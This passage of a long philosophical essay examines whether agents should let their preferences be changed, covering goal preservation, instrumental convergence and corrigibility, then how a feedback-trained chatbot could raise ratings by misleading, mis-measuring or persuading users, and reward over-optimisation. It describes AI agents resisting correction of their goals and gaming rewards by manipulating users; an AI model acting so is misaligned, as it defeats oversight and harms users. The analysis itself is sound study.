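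The derivation also assumes that an agent that keeps its preferences will act well on them, but people often don't. A smoker may care far more about his health than about cigarettes and still smoke every day. Refusing the pill would not lead him to *a₀*, so by his own current ranking he would do better to take it and lose the craving.

The argument also assumes that the agent has a single ranking of outcomes. Less formal versions start from the fact that preserving a goal helps to achieve it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a gap in a parallel argument about self-preservation, because staying in existence may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set. The argument about preserving goals has the same gap, since keeping one goal may hinder the others. U₀ closes this gap because it ranks outcomes by everything the agent cares about, but only agents with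 sufficiently orderly preferences have a U₀, which excludes the buyer of Christmas ornaments, whose preferences are circular.

Finally, the agent must care about what happens after a preference has gone. Someone who wants an ice cream this afternoon normally wants it only if she will still feel like one then, so she would lose nothing by taking a pill that removed the desire. Philosophers describe such a desire as conditional on its own persistence. Gandhi's wish that nobody be murdered is clearly not conditional in this way, and Ines's attachment to her sister probably isn't either. Ines's wish for a house by the sea might be. If so, her life after the pill would no longer frustrate that wish and would score −8, reducing her margin for refusing from 16 to 14.

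### An agent that would take the pill

Suppose Ines's only aim were the highest possible satisfaction score, measured by whatever preferences she held at the time. She would compare +6 with +20 and take the pill. She would be as consistent as the original Ines and as good at predicting her own behaviour. The only difference is that she would want a high score, while the original Ines wants her sister and her music.

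Everitt and colleagues draw this contrast for artificial agents. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. A "realistic" agent judges the whole future by its present utility function, and correctly predicts how a change to that function would affect its behaviour. Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

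They prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than make this replacement. The total value of a future is a discounted sum, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before. A utility of 1 at every step therefore adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the most that any future could be worth. If γ is 0.9, the maximum is 10. For comparison, using invented figures, good chess might earn an average of 0.3 per step, and the careless moves of an agent that no longer minds losing might earn 0.05.

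| | Keep wanting to win | Switch to a utility of 1 whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic agent's valuation | 3 | 10 |
| Realistic agent's valuation | 3 | 0.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent which starts with the best policy will only change itself in ways that leave its behaviour just as good by its original utility function, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The proof doesn't cover tampering with the reports the agent receives. A realistic chess-playing agent might still alter the program that announces who has won.

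*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal test for whether a goal encourages an agent to change that goal. The test caps the value of any future in which the goal changes at the value the agent could get by keeping it, then checks whether the best choices stay the same. When Ines cares only about her satisfaction score, the cap lowers the pill's value from +20 to +6. Refusing becomes as good as accepting, so the best choices have changed, which indicates an incentive to tamper. By her original preferences, the pill is worth −10, which is already below the cap, so the cap changes nothing.

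The contrast also explains how Heathwood could consistently refuse the billionaire's Brand-New Life while believing that it would benefit him more. A high satisfaction score may be what makes a person's life go well, even if it isn't what they mainly want. Ines's refusal is therefore only weak evidence for premise 6 of the pill argument, that the pill does not make her better off.

Her refusal is also poor evidence that her original preferences are worth keeping. If Ines took the pill by accident and someone then offered her an antidote, she would judge the offer by her new preferences. Her ordinary life scores −20 on those preferences and her current life scores +20, so she would refuse the antidote by a margin of 40. A Gandhi who had become a murderer would likewise refuse a cure. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent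 will therefore resist their attempts to correct it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* entry describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. He achieves a kind of coherence by intending to press the button, but it hardly follows that he ought to. The derivation shows that an agent that refuses to have its preferences changed is coherent in the same limited sense.

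### When the price is right

A threat, like the niece's treatment, can give Gandhi a reason to take the pill that outweighs the loss. If a kidnapper will kill ten hostages unless Gandhi takes it, and Gandhi expects that he would then murder two people before the police stopped him, taking the pill leads to fewer deaths. He might still refuse because giving in would encourage other kidnappers and put more lives at risk, which is also a reason by his present preferences.

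erratio raises a harder case, in which Gandhi is the only person who can kill a researcher about to complete a disastrously dangerous AI. The pill would enable him to do it. But if Gandhi simply wanted as few people as possible to die, he would already be willing to kill the researcher, and the pill would add nothing. It helps only if he couldn't bring himself to act, or if he objects to killing in a way that doesn't depend on the number of deaths. With an objection of that sort he might well refuse even to save everyone, because his ranking gives special weight to what he does himself.

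A commenter on the post compares the case to Greg Egan's short story "Axiomatic". In the story, a committed pacifist wants to kill the robber who shot his girlfriend, but his principles stop him. He buys an illegal drug that will make him believe that people don't matter. His present preferences conflict, and he uses the drug so that he can act on one of them.

An agent may also have reason to change its preferences when it bargains with others. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists preserving one's goals among the aims that many different agents would share, but makes an exception for situations where other agents respond to what those goals are. For example, an agent might give itself a preference for always honouring contracts so that others would be more willing to deal with it.

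Another commenter on erratio's post imagines two people trading their values. Alex has a talent for painting but only wants there to be more good music, while Beth has a talent for composing but only wants there to be more good paintings. Suppose each can produce ten good works a year in the art they are talented at, or two in the other. Each can take a pill that gives them the other's original preference.

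| | Beth takes the pill | Beth keeps her preference |
|---|---|---|
| Alex takes the pill | 10 pieces of music, 10 paintings | 0 pieces of music, 12 paintings |
| Alex keeps his preference | 12 pieces of music, 0 paintings | 2 pieces of music, 2 paintings |

Judged by their original preferences, Alex and Beth both do better if both take the pill than if neither does. But Alex gets more music by keeping his preference, whatever Beth does, and Beth likewise gets more paintings by keeping hers. They therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. The trade works only if each can make taking the pill conditional on the other taking it. If they could rely on each other's promises, they could keep their preferences and agree that Alex will paint and Beth will compose.

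Preferences about one's own character can count for or against changing. Ines may want to remain a person who cares about music, which would add to her 16 points. Noggle's Hansel wished he were less distractible, so he was right by his own standards to change. Charlie refuses, but a reader of erratio's post suggests that he might care about his family, whom his depression harms, and that this could outweigh his objection to living with a delusion.

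### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They challenge the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have used to predict how advanced AI will behave. The thesis is that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system would probably pursue them whatever its final goal was. Keeping that final goal is supposed to be one of these aims.

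Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Defenders of the thesis rely only on means-rationality, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take a required means to any goal it has. When Gandhi swallows the pill, he hasn't yet failed to prevent any murders. When he later fails, preventing murder is no longer his goal. So there seems to be no time when he neglects a goal he has.

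The convergence thesis is meant to cover the paperclip machine as well as Gandhi, so it can't depend on murder being wrong. *Instrumental Rationality* (Raz, 2005) assumes that facts about the value of an action are reasons for or against it, which would give Gandhi an excellent reason to refuse the pill. But that reason depends on a judgement about ends, and it gives the paperclip machine no reason to go on wanting paperclips.

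Southan has said in discussion that an AI might have other reasons to keep its goals even if instrumental rationality doesn't require it to. The paper gives no grounds for predicting that an agent would drop its goals.

Critics reply that Gandhi makes his mistake when he decides to take the pill. At that moment he still wants to prevent murders, knows that the pill will lead to some, and could refuse it. Similarly, if a woman wants to catch an early train but throws away her only alarm clock the night before and sleeps through the departure, she made her mistake when she threw away the clock.

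Gandhi's goal is that people not be murdered, and that includes people murdered after he stops caring. By that goal, a future in which he kills happily is as bad as one in which he kills with regret. A defender of the timing argument can reply that the woman still wants to catch the train when she misses it, so she fails to achieve a goal she has, whereas Gandhi no longer wants to prevent murder when he kills. This reply would work if Gandhi's goal were to avoid failing at whatever goals he has at the time, or if his wish to prevent murder applied only for as long as he had it, like the fancy for ice cream.

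Someone may also pursue an end irrationally over time without acting irrationally at any particular moment. *Instrumental Rationality and Proceeding Acceptably Over Time* discusses this view, which is Sergio Tenenbaum's. For example, a student might never finish her thesis because every day she puts it off for something she prefers to do, though no single day makes a difference. If Tenenbaum is right, Gandhi could be irrational over the whole period even if he is not irrational at any one time.

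In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines the convergence thesis using decision theory instead of a requirement to take the means to one's ends. He asks what a rational agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were selected at random, and finds a bias towards preserving those desires. This bias is weaker than a requirement, and many agents could still have good reason to change their desires, but it does support the practical prediction that concerned Bostrom.

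The timing objection doesn't affect the derivation from U₀, because the derivation doesn't use the principle that Southan, Ward and Semler attack. It relies on the rule that an agent should take the option with the highest expected U₀. An agent that takes the pill when refusing has a higher expected U₀ breaks this rule when it chooses, whatever it wants afterwards. Someone could deny that rationality requires the rule, but an agent that follows it will refuse the pill.

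The objection is stronger against the claim that any rational agent would refuse. An agent could have a goal only in the sense that it intends an end for now, without ranking the futures in which it no longer intends it. Means-rationality alone does not give that agent a U₀ that covers its whole future. Whether a person or machine would refuse the pill therefore depends on whether and how its current preferences rank futures in which it no longer has them. People's preferences differ in this respect, as the ice cream and murder examples show, and designers may be able to influence it in an AI system. *Corrigibility Transformation* aims to construct goals that give an agent no incentive to resist having them updated.

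## When changing one's preferences is reasonable

Ines's present preferences give her a reason to refuse the pill, but a friend who cared only about Ines's own good might still urge her to take it. The friend's advice would be about prudence, or what a person ought to do as far as her own interests go. On the usual view, the prudent choice is the one that best serves a person's welfare, so if the pill would give Ines the better life, she would be imprudent to refuse it. Dale Dorsey, whose rule about reasons resembles Dietz's choice-relative rule about benefit, rejects this view.

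### Faith and the pill that justifies itself

Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, argues from the case of Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She has the skill and training, and only one set of tests remains. She could take the tests and become an astronaut, or take a pill that would permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot. Yu simplifies the case by supposing that the pill would make her want to be a pilot exactly as strongly as she now wants to be an astronaut. Dorsey accepts that Faith would be equally well off either way, but thinks it would be imprudent of her to take the pill instead of the tests.

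To explain this, Dorsey separates a person's reasons from her total welfare. At any time, there is a list of things that would benefit her. On a preference theory, these are the things she wants, ranked by how strongly she wants them. Her reasons come from the items on the list. Faith's list includes being an astronaut, but it would include being a pilot only if she took the pill.

Faith might point out that she would then spend decades doing what she wanted. Dorsey replies that a fact cannot count in favour of an act if it would be a reason only because the person does the act, a principle from his 2021 book, *A Theory of Prudence*. Without a principle like this, Faith's choice would justify itself, as Ines's does under actualism.

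Unlike Dietz's rule, the principle doesn't make Faith's welfare vary from one observer to another, because it concerns reasons. But it implies that a person may have no prudential reason to do something that would make her better off. Dorsey calls taking the pill "aprudent", meaning that there is no prudential reason for or against it. Faith's mistake, on his account, is failing to become an astronaut.

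Yu thinks this goes too far. Suppose someone likes Japanese food and has never tried Burmese food, but would love Burmese food far more if she tried it. That future preference seems to be a reason to try it, even though she will have the preference only if she does. Dorsey could answer that she already wants to enjoy her meals, but that answer doesn't work for Yu's case of a man who badly wants to be taller. Nothing can change his height, but he would be much better off if he could come to want the height he has.

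Dorsey considers a similar case, which he credits to David Sobel, in which a person has an unachievable whim and could take a pill to want something achievable instead. He suggests that total welfare might provide weak reasons after all. He also doubts that a preference someone would happily trade away reflects her values in the way that matters for welfare. The tall man's wish may not be a whim, but he can't do anything to satisfy it, so if total welfare provides even a weak reason to change it, that reason may be enough.

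### Heathwood's reply

Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, defends the usual view that a person has prudential reason to do whatever would bring about something good for her, in proportion to how good it would be. Since Faith's two options are equally good for her, she has equal reason to choose either. Heathwood finds Dorsey's verdict somewhat appealing, but thinks the appeal comes from details of the story that are irrelevant to the principle.

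Heathwood starts by removing the pill. Faith still prefers to become an astronaut, but if she thought about the decision a little longer, she would come to prefer remaining a pilot, and that preference would last. She already has all the relevant information and can imagine both careers fully. More thought would simply give a pilot's life an appeal it had lacked. Her new preference would depend on her choosing to think, just as it depended on the pill in the original story, so Dorsey's principle implies that she should stop thinking and take the tests. Heathwood finds this implausible. Many people would say that, if anything, she should think for longer.

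Two other details may affect our judgement. Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for a long time, and some philosophers, including Dorsey, think we have reason to satisfy even desires we no longer have. Being an astronaut also looks like a greater achievement than being a pilot, though a purely subjective theory of welfare should give that no weight.

Heathwood therefore invents Riesen, who has to paint his new house. Local rules allow only white or grey, which cost the same and last equally well, and Riesen has never had any desire about the colour of a future house. After imagining both, he prefers white. If he thought about it for longer, he would come to prefer grey. He knows that he will always be glad of whichever colour he chooses, and that he would lose neither time nor peace of mind by thinking further. Dorsey's principle implies that Riesen should pick white now and that it would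 be a mistake to go on thinking. Heathwood says that it doesn't matter what Riesen does.

This seems right about Riesen, but the changes to the story removed something relevant along with the distortions. A person who wants a white house normally wants it because she expects to like it, and she would be content with grey if she came to like grey. Her preference is conditional on her continuing to have it, so she loses nothing when it goes. Faith's ambition, like Gandhi's objection to murder, need not be conditional in that way.

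We can test the principle more fairly by keeping the commitment and removing the other details. Suppose Tomas has just decided, wholeheartedly, to train as a doctor. If he thought about it for one more evening, he would become equally devoted to teaching. Medicine is not an old dream of his, and he considers neither career the greater achievement. It would be odd to warn him against the extra evening for his own sake, and equally odd to insist on it. Heathwood's verdict therefore holds in at least one case where the preference matters a great deal to the person.

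Suppose that a pill would turn Tomas into a devoted teacher. Many people will object again, although his scores are the same. Someone who follows Noggle in distinguishing authentic from alien desires will deny that the cause of the change is a distortion, because reflection makes a new aim Tomas's own and a pill does not. But Dorsey's principle applies to any preference that exists only because of the person's act, whether it comes from reflection or a pill, so Heathwood's cases count against the principle even if Dorsey is right about Faith.

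Yu offers a way for a preference theorist to agree with Dorsey about Faith without adopting his principle. Faith probably has desires that the story leaves out, such as to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, to avoid having a drug alter her mind, and to live a meaningful life. Suppose her ambition has strength 5 and her wish to keep it has strength 3. Becoming an astronaut satisfies both, for a total of 8. The pill gives her a satisfied desire of strength 5 but frustrates the wish of strength 3, for a total of 2.

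A modified pill might also make Faith want, with strength 3, to be rid of her old ambition. That would bring the total to 5, which is still less than 8. If this desire had strength 6, the two options would tie, and Yu accepts that prudence would then favour neither. He adds that self-respect might still give Faith a reason to take her existing commitments seriously.

Yu's explanation fits the contrast between Tomas's evening of thought and his pill, since few people want to protect their aims from their own reflection. But, as Zinke pointed out about higher-order preferences, the pill could first erase the wish to protect one's aims, and if erased wishes don't count, the tie returns.

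Even if Heathwood is right about Faith and Riesen, their cases give him less support than he needs for his view of Ines. Faith's options tie, and Riesen has almost nothing to lose. Ines scores +6 if she refuses the pill and +20 if she takes it, so the usual view implies that she has *more* reason to take it than to refuse it. We can agree that Riesen may as well end up with a grey house without agreeing that a passion for bus tickets could make up for losing a sister.

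### A cure with a side effect

Heathwood's last case is harder for Dorsey. Steven has major depression and doesn't care about the weather, or even about whether he will later live in a climate he likes. Either of two drugs would cure him completely, but Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. Steven lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold, and will stay there for the rest of his life.

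He should clearly take Drug C. But he will like cold weather only if he takes it, so according to Dorsey's principle, his future liking can't count as a reason to take the drug.

A defender of the principle could reply that it only restricts reasons *for* an act. Steven could then count the years of frustration that Drug W would cause as a reason against taking it, which is enough to favour Drug C. The drawback is that preferences created by an act would count against it when frustrated but never in its favour when satisfied, which is antifrustrationism again, applied to reasons instead of welfare.

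The combination implies that Steven has no reason to prefer Drug C to a third drug that would cure him and leave him indifferent to the weather. This implication is not obviously wrong. Dorsey's *Response to Heathwood and Bradley* (2024) appeared in the same journal issue as Heathwood's paper.

### Preferences that cannot be satisfied

Most sensible changes of preference involve neither a pill nor a tie. Zinke gives the examples of a girl who wants to be a pop star and a couple on honeymoon, whose preferences nobody can satisfy as they stand. Zinke thinks the girl should adapt her own preferences, whatever her parents do. Zinke treats perverse desires as the same kind of conflict as the couple's, because a person's desire to torture a cat conflicts with the cat's preferences.

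Zinke's principle allows us to change existing preferences only when satisfying them is impossible, which is too strict a test. Yu describes someone who wants to be a violinist but has no talent for music. She could try, but she would struggle to pay her bills and would have very low self-esteem. If she became an engineer, she would be happy and able to pay her bills, and she would come to want that career. She seems to have good reason to change her existing preference, even though satisfying it may not be impossible.

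We could relax the test to allow a change whenever keeping the old preference would involve a large loss. But if we count the satisfactions a person forgoes by not acquiring new preferences, we also have to count the 20 points that Ines forgoes by refusing her pill. It is safer to count only losses in the satisfaction of the person's other existing preferences. The would-be violinist already wants money and self-respect, so she has a reason to change even before she takes any interest in engineering. Ines's pill fails this test, because it would frustrate everything she now wants.

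Riesen's case is also a problem for the principle. He can easily have a white house, so under Zinke's rule, applied to his own choice, he should not think his way into preferring grey. Zinke intends the rule to be moral, not prudential, but it would be just as odd for a considerate friend to stop Riesen from thinking.

The girl's case partly answers Zinke's doubt that a preference utilitarian can justify the rule. Her parents don't deprive her of anything she could have had, so even someone who gives weight to her original ambition can approve of what they do. But this only explains why the change is permissible if her original ambition has weight, and Zinke asks why it should have any special weight.

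*The Desire Machine* considers two other standards for judging changes of desire, neither of which gives priority to what a person already wants. One is coherence, by which a change is reasonable if it makes a person's desires fit together better, for instance by removing a conflict between them or a desire that she wishes she didn't have. Ines's new passions don't develop coherently from her old ones, so her pill fails this standard.

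The essay rejects coherence as the standard for several reasons. An adult's desires are not a more coherent version of those she had at five, and that is no failure of reason. A person with no desires is perfectly coherent, but she would be better off if she gained some. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia would also meet the standard, since it fit his other desires.

The other standard is whether a desire is *fitting*. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and the essay argues that a desire is similarly fitting when its object is desirable for the person. Satisfying a more fitting desire then adds more to the person's welfare. For example, suppose Ines's original desires are fully fitting, while her desires for quiz shows and bus tickets are a quarter as fitting. Her ordinary life still scores +6, but her life after the pill scores 20 × ¼ = +5, so the pill makes her slightly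 worse off.

The essay acknowledges that this theory is no longer purely subjective. The theory also doesn't account for everything Ines loses. If the pill gave her a passion for marine biology, which is presumably fully fitting, her score after the pill would be +20 again, and the theory would recommend a pill that ends her closeness to her sister.

### Comparing lives when each has its own preferences

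When a choice will change what someone wants, we also have to decide which of her preferences should determine the better life for her: her current ones, those she would have in one of the possible lives, or some combination. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) shows that two natural answers contradict each other.

One answer, which he calls World-Bound Well-Being, is that a life is good for someone if she would favour it while living it. Favouring a life means having a positive attitude towards it, not just ranking it above some alternative. The other answer, Dominance, is that one life is better for someone than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led.

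Bykvist mentions a philosopher who could take a job in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a folk fiddler. The figures below are those he uses to derive the contradiction, with these careers as labels. Positive numbers mean that she favours a life, negative numbers that she dislikes it, and zero that she is indifferent.

| | Her attitude to the Oxford life | Her attitude to the Swedish life |
|---|---|---|
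| If she lives in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If she lives in Sweden | +8 | +6 |

She prefers the Oxford life wherever she lives, so Dominance implies that it is better for her. But she would be indifferent to her life if she lived in Oxford, and would favour it if she lived in Sweden. By World-Bound Well-Being, the Swedish life is therefore good for her and the Oxford life is not. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so the two principles contradict each other.

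If a person knew in advance how her attitudes would change, this might remove the conflict between her present and future preferences in some cases. Bykvist imagines a bachelor who wants to marry only if he will still want to be married afterwards. If he learns that he won't, he will stop wanting to marry. But someone who believes that marriage is sacred may want to marry even if he will later stop wanting to be married, so learning this need not change his mind.

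Bykvist rejects Dominance, which has the further defect that it can rank three possible lives, A, B and C, in a circle. Suppose a person would rank them, from best to worst, C, A, B if she lived A, A, B, C if she lived B, and B, C, A if she lived C. She would prefer A to B whether she lived A or B, B to C whether she lived B or C, and C to A whether she lived C or A. Dominance therefore makes A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, although her preferences in each life are orderly.

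Bykvist's own answer is to look only at the diagonal of the table, where each number represents the philosopher's attitude to the life she is leading. She would be indifferent to life in Oxford if she lived there and would favour life in Sweden if she lived there, so the Swedish life is better for her. Bykvist says that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for her.

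For Ines, the diagonal contains +6 for her ordinary life and +20 for her life after the pill. If these scores measure how much she would favour each life, Bykvist's method ranks life after the pill higher. Unlike actualism, the method gives a stable comparison, but it leaves out her original preferences, as the standard theory does.

But his argument does not settle Ines's case. He assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout each life, whereas Ines has already spent years caring about her sister. He says that his solution does not cover conflicts between a person's preferences at different times. He also asks only which life is better for a person, so Dorsey could accept his answer and still deny that Ines has a reason to choose that life.

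### Later gladness and unfamiliar lives

Even without a theory, people often consider their future attitudes when deciding what to do. Someone tempted to skip an evening's work might work anyway because she expects to be glad tomorrow that she did. In a 2009 paper on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, Elizabeth Harman asks when such a prediction is a good reason to act.

In an example Harman takes from Parfit, a teenage girl is deciding whether to have a baby now or wait until she is older and can give a child a better start. If she has a baby now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait. Her gladness will be reasonable, but it doesn't show that having a baby now is the right choice. In another example, parents can give their deaf baby a treatment that would allow him to hear. If they refuse, they may come to love the person he grows into and not wish he had been different. Harman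 argues that this prediction doesn't justify refusing the treatment either. It can be reasonable to be attached to the people and lives we have, even when a different choice would have been better.

Ines should be equally careful with the prediction that she will be glad she took the pill. She will be glad if she takes it, because it will have changed what she cares about, but she will also be glad if she refuses. The two predictions can't both show that she is making the better choice. In the evening's work example, the worker would be glad if she worked and sorry if she didn't, so both predictions favour working.

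L. A. Paul questions whether people can make such predictions at all. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses choices such as having a first child, and an imaginary offer to become a vampire. Some experiences teach a person what something is like, which she couldn't have learned any other way, and some change her core preferences. When one experience does both, she can't imagine the new life well enough to work out in advance how much she would value it. Even if she could, it would be unclear whether to value it by her present preferences or her future ones. Asking existing vampires doesn't solve the problem, because although they are all delighted, they formed that view after becoming vampires.

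Paul suggests that in such cases a person can decide whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. If Ines has no interest in discovering this, she can refuse for that reason.

The pill cases leave out Paul's first difficulty because the scores are given, whereas in real decisions people would have to guess them. But people can sometimes choose reasonably without knowing what a life would be like. Gandhi can refuse the murder pill without knowing how it feels to enjoy killing, because he objects to the deaths and not to the feeling. Similarly, Ines knows she would lose touch with her sister, whatever it is like to love bus tickets. This difficulty is most serious when someone chooses a life mainly for how it would feel to live it.

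### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a decision-maker should combine the preferences of her past, present and future selves instead of relying on those of one self. Each self assigns a value to each possible life, and the decision-maker uses a weighted average of those values. A past self may have a claim to some weight because she made sacrifices that benefit the present self. A future self has a claim because she will have to live with the result.

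To apply this to Ines, suppose that her past self had the same preferences as her present self. If she refuses the pill, her future self will have them too, so all three give her ordinary life +6 and the average is +6 whatever the weights. If she takes the pill, her past and present selves give the resulting life −10 and her future self gives it +20. Writing *f* for the weight of her future self, the average is

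20*f* − 10(1 − *f*) = 30*f* − 10.

The pill wins if this is greater than 6, which requires *f* to be more than 16/30, or about 0.53.

| Weight of past, present and future selves | Ordinary life | Life after the pill | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | +6 | −1 | Refuse |
| One third each | +6 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | +6 | +8 | Take it |

These calculations assume, like the original argument, that the scores of Ines's different selves share a common scale. The results also depend heavily on the weights. If Ines weighted every year of her adult life equally, she would take the pill at 40, with 20 adult years behind her and 40 ahead, because *f* would be two thirds and the pill would score +10. At 60, with 40 adult years behind her and 20 ahead, she would refuse the same pill, because *f* would be one third and the pill would score 0.

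Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting the weights, so Ines could give her future self little enough weight that she shouldn't take this pill. But even with *f* at 0.1, she should still take a pill that gave her a life worth more than +150 by her new preferences. Giving no weight to preferences that the pill creates would rule out such pills, but it would also bring back Dorsey's principle and its difficulty about Steven.

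The method also has trouble with Riesen, for the opposite reason. Suppose he prefers white with strength 2, but would come to prefer grey with strength 2 if he thought for longer. If he paints the house white now, his present and future selves both rate the result +2. If he thinks for longer and paints it grey, his future self rates it +2 but his present self rates it −2. The average for grey is lower whenever his present self has any weight, so by this method he ought to stop thinking and paint the house white.

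He escapes this conclusion if he wants a house in whichever colour he will go on liking. His present self then gives +2 to both outcomes, so, as Heathwood says, it doesn't matter what he does. Ines's attachment to her sister is probably not like that. Her present self gives the life after the pill −10 even though she knows how fond of bus tickets she would become.

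## How a system trained on feedback can raise its score without serving the user

In the cases so far, somebody decides whether a person's preferences should change. When a company trains an AI system on its users' reactions, the users' preferences can change without anyone deciding they should, because users may react better once they want something different. But the system can also get better reactions without changing what anyone wants.

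### From a user's wants to a trained policy

Suppose Nora plans a holiday with a travel company's chatbot. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's *policy* determines how likely it is to give each response in each situation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that a language model's policy is a probability distribution over the next token, and that the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model gives that reply 18 per cent of the time.

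A *reward function* assigns a number to each response. In reinforcement learning, developers let the policy generate responses, score them with the reward function, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If *x* is a request, *y* is a response and *r* is the reward function, the adjustments aim to increase

J = the average of r(x, y) over the requests that arrive and the responses the policy gives.

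What Nora wants affects J only if *r* reflects it.

Sometimes users' behaviour supplies the reward directly. A recommender system, which chooses articles or videos to show people, might receive 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. For chatbots, it would be slow and expensive to have people score every response during training, so developers often train a *reward model* to predict people's judgements. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to assign scores that fit their choices. Under the usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is

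1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A lead of one point therefore means that about 73 per cent of judgements should favour A. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how developers then use the reward model to train the language model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Several steps therefore separate Nora's wants from the chatbot's policy. She, or a paid worker in her place, judges what the chatbot offers. The company records the judgement, fits a reward model to many such records, and adjusts the policy to score well on that model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the underlying assumption that raising the proxy reward used in training should also raise the true reward, which captures what people prefer, if the proxy is a good stand-in for it. An error at any step can make this assumption false. If Nora's wants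 change along the way, it can also become unclear what the true reward is.

### Three routes to a rating of 0.9

Suppose Nora wants a quiet week by a lake. If the chatbot searches hard, it can find a cottage that mostly suits her, and she will rate the result 0.7 out of 1. The company also has unsold places on a cruise, which is worth only 0.3 by her present preferences. There are three ways the chatbot could book her the cruise and still earn a score of 0.9.

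The system could mislead her, for example by telling her that the ship spends the week moored on a peaceful lake and asking for her rating before she leaves home. Her preferences haven't changed and the trip won't satisfy them, but she believes it will.

The chatbot could steer the process that estimates Nora's preferences. Suppose the company has the chatbot ask one member of each household what kind of holiday the household wants, and scores the booking by the answer. Nora's husband loves cruises, so the chatbot asks him. Nora has no false beliefs about the ship and her preferences haven't changed, but the company is wrong about what she wants.

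The system could instead change Nora's preferences. Without telling her anything false, it describes life on board so often and so warmly that she comes to long for it. She takes the cruise, gets what she now wants, and rates it 0.9.

| What the chatbot does | Number recorded | Worth by her original preferences | Worth by the preferences she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the cottage | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
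| Misleads her about the cruise | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Steers the estimate of what she wants | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Persuades her to want the cruise | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Of the three, only changing Nora's preferences is an exact analogue of the pill. Misleading her and steering the estimate are failures of measurement, like the courier's false delivery notice. The company could discover either of them by telling Nora the facts and asking her directly, since she would then say 0.3. If it had changed her preferences, she would still say 0.9 after hearing the facts.

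A company that relies on ratings will compare 0.7 with 0.9 and favour persuasion, just as the standard preference theory favours Ines's pill. The company also assumes that Nora's ratings before and after the change share one scale, which is premise 3 of the pill argument.

Real cases may combine these routes. If the chatbot makes Nora long for the cruise by lying about the food, she has both a false belief and a new preference. Telling her the truth would show how much of her enthusiasm depended on the lie.

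### Misleading the judgement

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This can happen without anyone lying, because a reward model learns from limited data and so overrates some responses and underrates others. A policy trained to score highly on it will produce good responses, but also overrated ones.

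In the simplest version, the proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise. If the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 2 points above average on the true score. Gao and colleagues call this "regressional" Goodhart. The improvement is smaller than the proxy score suggests, but responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average.

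Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled the better response in each pair, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With both methods, harder optimisation at first raised the gold score and then lowered it, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

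For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the responses away from those of the original policy. More precisely, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, and is back where it started when *d* is 5. Any further optimisation leaves the responses worse than if nobody had optimised them at all. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with *n* up to 60,000.

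Some training methods learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in these methods too, with GPT-4 as the judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

More recent work asks how far a given amount of data allows optimisation to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

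√min(log M, K),

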